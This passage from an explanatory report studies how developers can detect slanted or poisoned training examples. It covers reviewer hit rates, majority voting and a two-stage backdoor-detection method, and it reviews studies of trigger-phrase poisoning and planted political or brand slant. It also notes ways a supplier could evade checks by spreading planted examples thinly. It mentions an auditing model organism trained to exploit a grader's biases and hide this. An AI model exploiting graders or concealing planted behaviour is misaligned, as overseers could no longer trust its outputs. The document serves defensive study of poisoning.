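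Software can read a whole collection, which people can't, but someone has to specify what it should look for. A word search needs a list of words, a classifier needs examples already labelled as slanted or fair, and a language model needs a description of the fault. To find the slant in 200 tram answers, a program would have to group those answers and count their final recommendations. A developer who didn't already suspect a problem with the tram answers might never ask for that count.

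Another approach is to train the model and then look for changes in its behaviour. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tested a method for finding planted content that affects one kind of task. In one case, they trained a model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus a few poems that mentioned Guatemala, and it then mentioned Guatemala in 87 per cent of the verses it wrote. They made 108 such models, varying the task, the planted content and the number of planted examples (10, 30 or 50). They counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60 per cent of the model's responses to the targeted task, and 53 attacks succeeded.

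The first stage of the method looks for the targeted task. It gives the model the opening of a response to each of 141 tasks, and compares the probabilities it assigns to the next token with those of the original model before training. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities, m is their average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is zero when the models agree exactly. The three tasks with the highest average D go on to the second stage, which samples 90 responses from each model and looks for words or phrases that keep appearing in the trained model's responses and never in the original's. If one of these appears in at least 60 per cent of the responses, the method reports an attack.

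When Sun and colleagues told the second stage which task was the target, it detected 49 of the 53 successful attacks. It raised no false alarms in 430 tests on tasks in clean models. These results are partly to be expected, because the 60 per cent standard for a successful attack is also the threshold for detecting one. A successful attack must therefore be detected if the planted content includes a word that the original model never uses on that task, as it did in 35 of the 53.

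The other cases are more informative about slant. Three successful attacks made the model write about birds, and the method missed two of them because the original model also mentioned birds in its verses. A slanted answer about trams uses ordinary words such as "track", "depot" and "budget", which the original model would use too. The method would therefore discard those words, even if the trained model now recommended the bus every time.

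With both stages, the method correctly identified the task in 45 of the 53 successful attacks and flagged 1 of 30 clean models. It does not need the training data or any knowledge of what was planted, but it does need access to the model before and after training, including the probabilities of at least the five most likely next tokens. It also needs a list of tasks that includes the target. When Sun and colleagues removed the target from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. When they skipped the first stage and checked every task on the list, the method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

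Varied training data also makes the first stage less reliable. In a test with 12 poisoned models, the method found the right task for eight when the ordinary examples covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when they covered 40 or 100. Developers rarely train on only 20 kinds of task. Passing ten tasks to the second stage brought the number of successes back to eight, at more than three times the cost.

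People can also audit a model by questioning it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model for practising this. It replicates an earlier model, which its developers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader and to conceal this. Four human teams had investigated that earlier model. Questioning could help with datasets like the lists of numbers that pass on a love of cats, since someone could ask the trained model about animals.

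### Seeding a batch with known items

A developer can also test its own reviewers by hiding items with known answers in their normal work. For slant, it could write a slanted and a balanced answer to each of 100 questions, then add the slanted answer to the batch for half the questions and the balanced answer for the rest. The reviewers' flags on these items would give their hit rate and false-alarm rate. The developer would remove the items before training. Some of the slanted answers should favour trams and some should oppose them, since a team that shares an opinion may catch only one kind.

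When a developer tests reviewers with planted answers, it has to choose the slants in advance, and the result applies only to slants of that sort. The result will also be imprecise. If reviewers caught 15 of 50 slanted answers, their hit rate would be 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 44 per cent. The test can also overstate how well reviewers do if slanted answers are more common in it than usual. Mixing the 50 slanted answers with 5,000 others would keep their share at about 1 per cent, but reviewers would have to read the other 5,000 as well.

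Seeded items might also improve reviewers' performance, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets, including having them work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

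Epping and colleagues had better results in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. One in three of the cell pictures had a known answer, and people got feedback only on those. Of the remaining pictures, 20 per cent showed cancerous cells. When the share was the same among the known pictures, individuals missed between 35 and 40 per cent of the cancerous cells. When half of the known pictures showed cancerous cells, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms, so feedback seems mainly to have lowered their threshold for calling a cell cancerous.

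The more interesting improvement came from asking some of them for a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the known pictures to correct each person's estimates, averaged nine people's estimates for each picture, and then corrected the average with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the average estimate and f is the corrected one. The known pictures determine α, which stretches or compresses the estimates, and β, which moves them all up or down. When 20 per cent of the known pictures showed cancerous cells, the corrected groups missed about 9 per cent of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of healthy ones. Groups of nine who had answered yes or no missed 28 per cent of cancerous cells. The second correction was necessary because correcting only the individual estimates had made people miss more cancerous cells.

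This works because rarity changes people's threshold, not their d′. If reviewers report how suspicious they are, the developer can choose the threshold. But changing the threshold can't make up for a low d′. With a d′ of 0.4, about that of the Japanese doctors who judged overstated conclusions, reviewers would have to flag about 55 per cent of ordinary texts to catch 70 per cent of slanted ones.

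None of these seeding experiments used slanted text. The BMJ's tests of peer reviewers come closer, but the editors planted flaws in research methods, which are easier to define than slant. A developer who seeds slanted answers knows which ones it meant to be slanted, but it could be wrong that its control answers are balanced. People on both sides of the tram debate should check the control answers before anyone counts a flag on one as a false alarm.

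## From detection rates to a whole dataset

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 training examples, of which 250, or 0.25 per cent, are planted. Its reviewers flag 30 per cent of the planted examples and 10 per cent of the ordinary ones, a d′ of about 0.8. These figures are illustrative, though crowdworkers looking for biased words in Wikipedia sentences also had a success rate of 30 per cent. The calculations assume that the planted examples are scattered at random and equally easy to catch, and that reviewers flag as readily when planted examples are rare as when they are common. The last assumption is probably too optimistic, given the low-prevalence effect.

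### One reviewer per example

If the developer checks 1,000 examples at random, the chance that at least one is planted is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^1000 ≈ 0.92

This sounds reassuring, but a reviewer still has to notice it. The chance that a reviewer flags at least one planted example is

1 − (1 − 0.0025 × 0.3)^1000 ≈ 0.53

So nearly half of such checks would flag no planted examples. In the rest, the developer would have to pick out the planted example from among about 100 false alarms.

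Reading all 100,000 examples and deleting whatever reviewers flag would remove 75 planted examples and leave 175. It would also delete 9,975 ordinary examples. Better reviewers help a lot with the planted examples but, if their false-alarm rate stays at 10 per cent, not with the ordinary ones:

| Hit rate | Chance that a check of 1,000 flags a planted example | Planted examples left after reading everything | Flags that are right |
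|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53% | 175 | 1 in 134 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 125 | 1 in 81 |
| 0.8 | 86% | 50 | 1 in 51 |

At a hit rate of 0.3, half of the flags would be right only if reviewers wrongly flagged no more than about 1 ordinary example in 1,330. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found the same problem when they asked language models to detect covert agendas in chatbot answers. GPT-4.1, now an old model, caught 88 per cent of manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others when told which kind of manipulation to look for. Without that hint, it caught 80 per cent and wrongly flagged 19 per cent. At those rates, about 1 flag in 46 would be right in the collection above with the hint, and 1 in 96 without it. The manipulation in their test was overt, so a mild slant would probably be harder to catch.

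A clean result is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss planted examples. Suppose the developer investigates every flag in its sample of 1,000 and finds nothing planted. If its reviewers catch every planted example, it can be 95 per cent confident that the whole collection holds no more than about 300 of them. If they catch three in ten, the limit rises to about 1,000. A developer that reports a clean sample should therefore also report its reviewers' hit rate.

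### Three reviewers per example

The obvious improvement is to have three people read each example. If they judge independently, the majority-vote formula used for the blood-cell pictures gives the chance that at least two flag a planted example. With a hit rate of h, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − h)³

The same formulas give the false-alarm rates.

| Rule for removing an example | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Planted examples left | Ordinary examples removed |
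|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 0.3 | 0.1 | 175 | 9,975 |
| At least two of three flag it | 0.216 | 0.028 | 196 | 2,793 |
| At least one of three flags it | 0.657 | 0.271 | 86 | 27,032 |

When each reviewer catches less than half of the planted examples, a majority vote of three reviewers leaves more of them in the dataset than a single reviewer would, and costs three times as much. If each reviewer catches half, the majority also catches half, and if each catches 80 per cent, the majority catches 90 per cent.

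Majority voting reduces total errors here from 10,150 to 2,989, but only because it wrongly flags thousands fewer ordinary examples. It can still look like a success if judged by its overall error rate, which is the measure *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) uses.

Acting on any single flag catches far more planted examples, but it also means acting on more than a quarter of the collection. That may be acceptable if flagged examples get a second look instead of being deleted. The developer could also ask each reviewer to rate how suspicious an example seems and add up the three ratings, instead of counting votes. On the bell-curve model, three independent reviewers who each have a d′ of 0.76 have a combined d′ of 0.76 × √3, or about 1.3. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, they would catch about 51 per cent of the planted examples.

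Comparing examples in pairs also avoids relying on each reviewer's personal threshold. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) simulated biased and careless raters and found comparisons more reliable than majority votes on single items, although the advantage shrank somewhat with more votes.

### When reviewers miss the same examples

Three reviewers don't usually make independent mistakes. Suppose all three hold a view that half of the planted examples support, and they never flag those examples. Each independently flags 60 per cent of the rest, so each still has an overall hit rate of 0.3. Acting on any reviewer's flag then catches 47 per cent of the planted examples, instead of the 66 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. Adding seven more reviewers with the same blind spot would raise this only to 50 per cent, whereas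 ten independent reviewers would catch 97 per cent.

Replacing one of the three reviewers with someone who has the opposite blind spot raises the share of planted examples caught from 47 to 72 per cent. The new reviewer and the one they replaced each flag 30 per cent of planted examples, but they flag different ones.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result for majority votes. As a committee grows, its majority ends up wrong on exactly those cases where its members are each more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a committee of n is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies:

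n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between the members' votes. The three reviewers who share a blind spot have a γ of 0.43 on planted examples, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent reviewers. No committee can be equivalent to more than 1/γ independent reviewers, so at this correlation even a thousand reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than two and a half.

A correlation this high is realistic, at least for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. With independent judges, the expected number was less than one. People may be more varied than language models, but the crowdworkers that Recasens and colleagues tested also tended to fail on the same sentences.

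### Counting which side the answers favour

So far, reviewers have had to recognise each planted example. A developer can also ask them an easier question, which side each answer favours, and then count the answers favouring each side.

Suppose that the collection has 1,000 ordinary answers about trams, half ending in favour of the tram and half in favour of the bus, and that all 250 planted examples are tram answers favouring the bus. Now 750 of 1,250 answers, or 60 per cent, favour the bus. The number of answers that someone has to read to notice the shift is approximately

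n = ((1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

where p₀ is the neutral share, 0.5, and p₁ is the shifted share, 0.6. The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm on a neutral batch at 5 per cent, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real shift of this size at 80 per cent. The answer is about 153. A neutral batch of that size would have 76 or 77 answers in favour of the bus, and the developer would investigate if it found about 87 or more.

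This is much better than the random check, which had a 53 per cent chance of flagging anything planted after 1,000 readings. It works even if the reader finds none of the answers suspicious. But the count only shows that the tram answers lean towards the bus, not which of them are planted.

People will sometimes misjudge which side an answer favours. If they are right 75 per cent of the time, whichever side it favours, a true share of 60 per cent will look like 55 per cent. That halves the gap from an even split and roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, to about 616. At 90 per cent accuracy, about 240 would be needed. Two raters in the co-writing experiment agreed on which side a sentence took 84 per cent of the time, so 75 per cent may be too low for text that openly takes a side.

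Mistakes that favour one side are worse, because reading more answers doesn't correct them. Coders who correctly recognise 90 per cent of pro-bus answers but only 60 per cent of pro-tram ones would report that 65 per cent of an evenly split batch favoured the bus. A developer could catch this by having the same coders read a comparison batch without knowing which batch is which.

### The neutral baseline and the topic

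The test also needs a known neutral baseline, and 50 per cent is often the wrong one. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the training collections it examined. Left-leaning documents therefore made up between 62 and 86 per cent of the documents that leaned either way. A test for a leftward shift from 50 per cent would flag every one of those collections, even if nobody had planted anything.

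The developer could instead compare one supplier's tram answers with those of an unconnected supplier. Because both shares are then uncertain, it would need about 305 answers from each to detect a difference between 50 and 60 per cent. The comparison can only show that the suppliers differ, so it will not reveal a lean that both share.

The developer also has to guess which topic to test. If it tested 100 fair topics, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it should expect five false alarms. Even if it knew which direction to look in, keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 100 topics to about 5 per cent would require about 424 answers per topic, or 42,400 in total.

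A supplier could escape this test by spreading planted examples thinly. If 50 topics each have 1,000 evenly split ordinary answers and five planted ones, the share of answers favouring the planted side rises only from 50 to 50.2 per cent on each topic. Planted text spread this thinly could still do harm. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that spreading a fixed amount of a different kind of bad data across more topics made the model's behaviour worse. That result comes from one model and doesn't involve slant, so it may not apply here.

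### How many planted examples are enough?

Whether leaving 175 planted examples is a failure depends on how many it takes to change a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give the best-known answer in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

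Whether the planted items worked depended on their number and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. The same was true when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on a smaller dataset, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

If the illustrative collection also needed 250 examples to produce the behaviour, reviewers who removed 75 might or might not prevent it, since the experiment didn't test 175. But the protection would be weak, because a supplier whose examples faced a hit rate of 0.3 would need to deliver only 357 for 250 to survive. At a hit rate of 0.8 the supplier would need to deliver 1,250, and that many would be much easier to notice as a group.

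Producing gibberish after a set phrase is very different from showing a slant against trams. Souly and colleagues did not test broader behaviours, or whether the gibberish would persist through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain far more text than 250 short answers.

### Count or share?

Later experiments on preferences and political slant give a more complicated picture. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added text favouring one company over a rival to the training data of small models. They then measured how often each model found a statement favouring that company more probable than the same statement with the names swapped. They report the planted text as a share of all tokens. But because each model trained on about 40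 tokens per parameter, it is possible to work out the amount as well:

| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens (approximate) | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

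Similar amounts of planted text had similar effects, even when their shares of the training data differed tenfold. When planted text made up 0.001 per cent of the data for both models, the larger model received about 11 times as much of it and shifted nearly four times as far. This suggests that amount matters more than share for a preference between two brands, as it did for gibberish. The larger model might also learn more from each item, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

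The amounts are much larger than 250 short answers, though. At roughly 50 tokens an item, 260,000 tokens is about 5,000 items. Most of the preference also disappeared when Graf and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the rise at the highest planted share fell from 19.0 points to 2.6.

Far fewer examples can matter in the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a finished model. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 examples at a time. One set contained 200 right-leaning economics answers, all factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. Training on it moved the model right on criminal justice and the environment as well as economics. Fifty workplace advice answers moved another copy left about 90 per cent as far as 200 left-leaning economics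 answers did.

In those runs the whole collection leaned one way. When Graham and colleagues added an equal number of generic examples, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning model kept a significant shift in only two of ten subject areas. The number of slanted examples hadn't changed, so their share of the dataset evidently mattered. This experiment therefore doesn't show that 200 slanted answers would have the same effect among 100,000 others.

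A plausible reason for the difference is that clean data almost never contains the strange phrase that makes a model produce gibberish, so training on that data doesn't correct the behaviour. A political lean affects how the model answers ordinary questions, so every ordinary example pushes it slightly back towards its usual manner. If that is right, a developer can dilute a broad slant with more clean data, but not a narrow, hidden behaviour.

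Other studies suggest that the share of planted text matters, but they don't settle the question. In tests by Bowen and colleagues, a biased share of 2 per cent, which would be 2,000 examples in this collection, was enough to give GPT-4o a strong political bias. *Layer of Truth* (2025) trained models on text containing false facts. The models preferred the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time at a planted ratio of 0.1, and 27 to 33 per cent of the time at 0.5. But a higher ratio normally also means more planted text.

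Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage to a model instead of a particular belief. They found that the damage grew with the planted share ε roughly as

damage ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Under a law like this there is no safe number, but every removal helps. If a were 1, removing 30 per cent of the bad text would prevent 30 per cent of the damage, and if a were 2, it would prevent about half. Whether slant follows the same law is unknown.

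State media is the closest thing to a real case. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 further on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. This additional training used only scripted articles, so the experiment doesn't show how many would be needed in a mixed dataset.

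### Where to sample

A uniform random sample is a poor way to find slant that is concentrated in particular subjects. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for documents that shared long passages with state-scripted or state-selected news. They found matches in 1.64 per cent of all documents, but in 3.28 to 23.98 per cent of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. A random sample of 1,000 Chinese documents would contain about 16 matches, while 1,000 documents on the subject with the highest rate would contain about 240.

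State media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). A developer who sampled the whole web at random would read almost no Uyghur and could easily miss the state media in it.

In some languages, even ordinary text is not a neutral baseline. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, points out that Russian law suppresses views that contradict official positions on certain topics. Russian web pages on those topics can therefore lean one way even if nobody planted them. For this reason, the model's developers filtered the Russian data by topic.

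### Sorting flags by supplier

Records of where each example came from can make even weak reviewers useful. Suppose the 100,000 examples came from 50 suppliers, 2,000 from each, and one supplier planted all 250. If reviewers with a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 read everything, they would flag about 200 examples from each honest supplier, with a standard deviation of 13. They would flag about 250 from the dishonest one, 75 planted and 175 ordinary. That is almost four standard deviations above the count expected from an honest supplier, which would be surprising even among 50 suppliers.

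Only 1 flag in 134 is right across the whole collection, but 3 in 10 are right among the flags on this supplier's examples, even though the reviewers are no better than before. The developer could then read the rest of the supplier's work more closely, or stop using that work. Without a record of who supplied each example, the extra 50 flags would go unnoticed among the other 10,000.

An honest supplier might also get extra flags because it writes about contested subjects. The fairest comparison is therefore between suppliers that answer similar questions and have the same reviewers. Reviewers don't need to know the suppliers' names, as long as the developer can match flags to suppliers afterwards.

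For machine-written examples, the record should name the model that wrote them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a model could pass on a preference for an animal by faithfully paraphrasing unrelated text, or even text that contradicted the preference. A developer who knew which model had written the paraphrases could question that model directly. For selected data, such as the preference pairs that Hu and colleagues studied, the developer would also need to know what the supplier had left out.

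Records of where text came from are less helpful once the text has been copied to other sites. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to web pages where anyone can post without logging in, which is sensible for text that someone adds to another person's site. But only 12 per cent of the documents that matched Chinese state media came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have missed most of them. Developers also need to search for copied passages.
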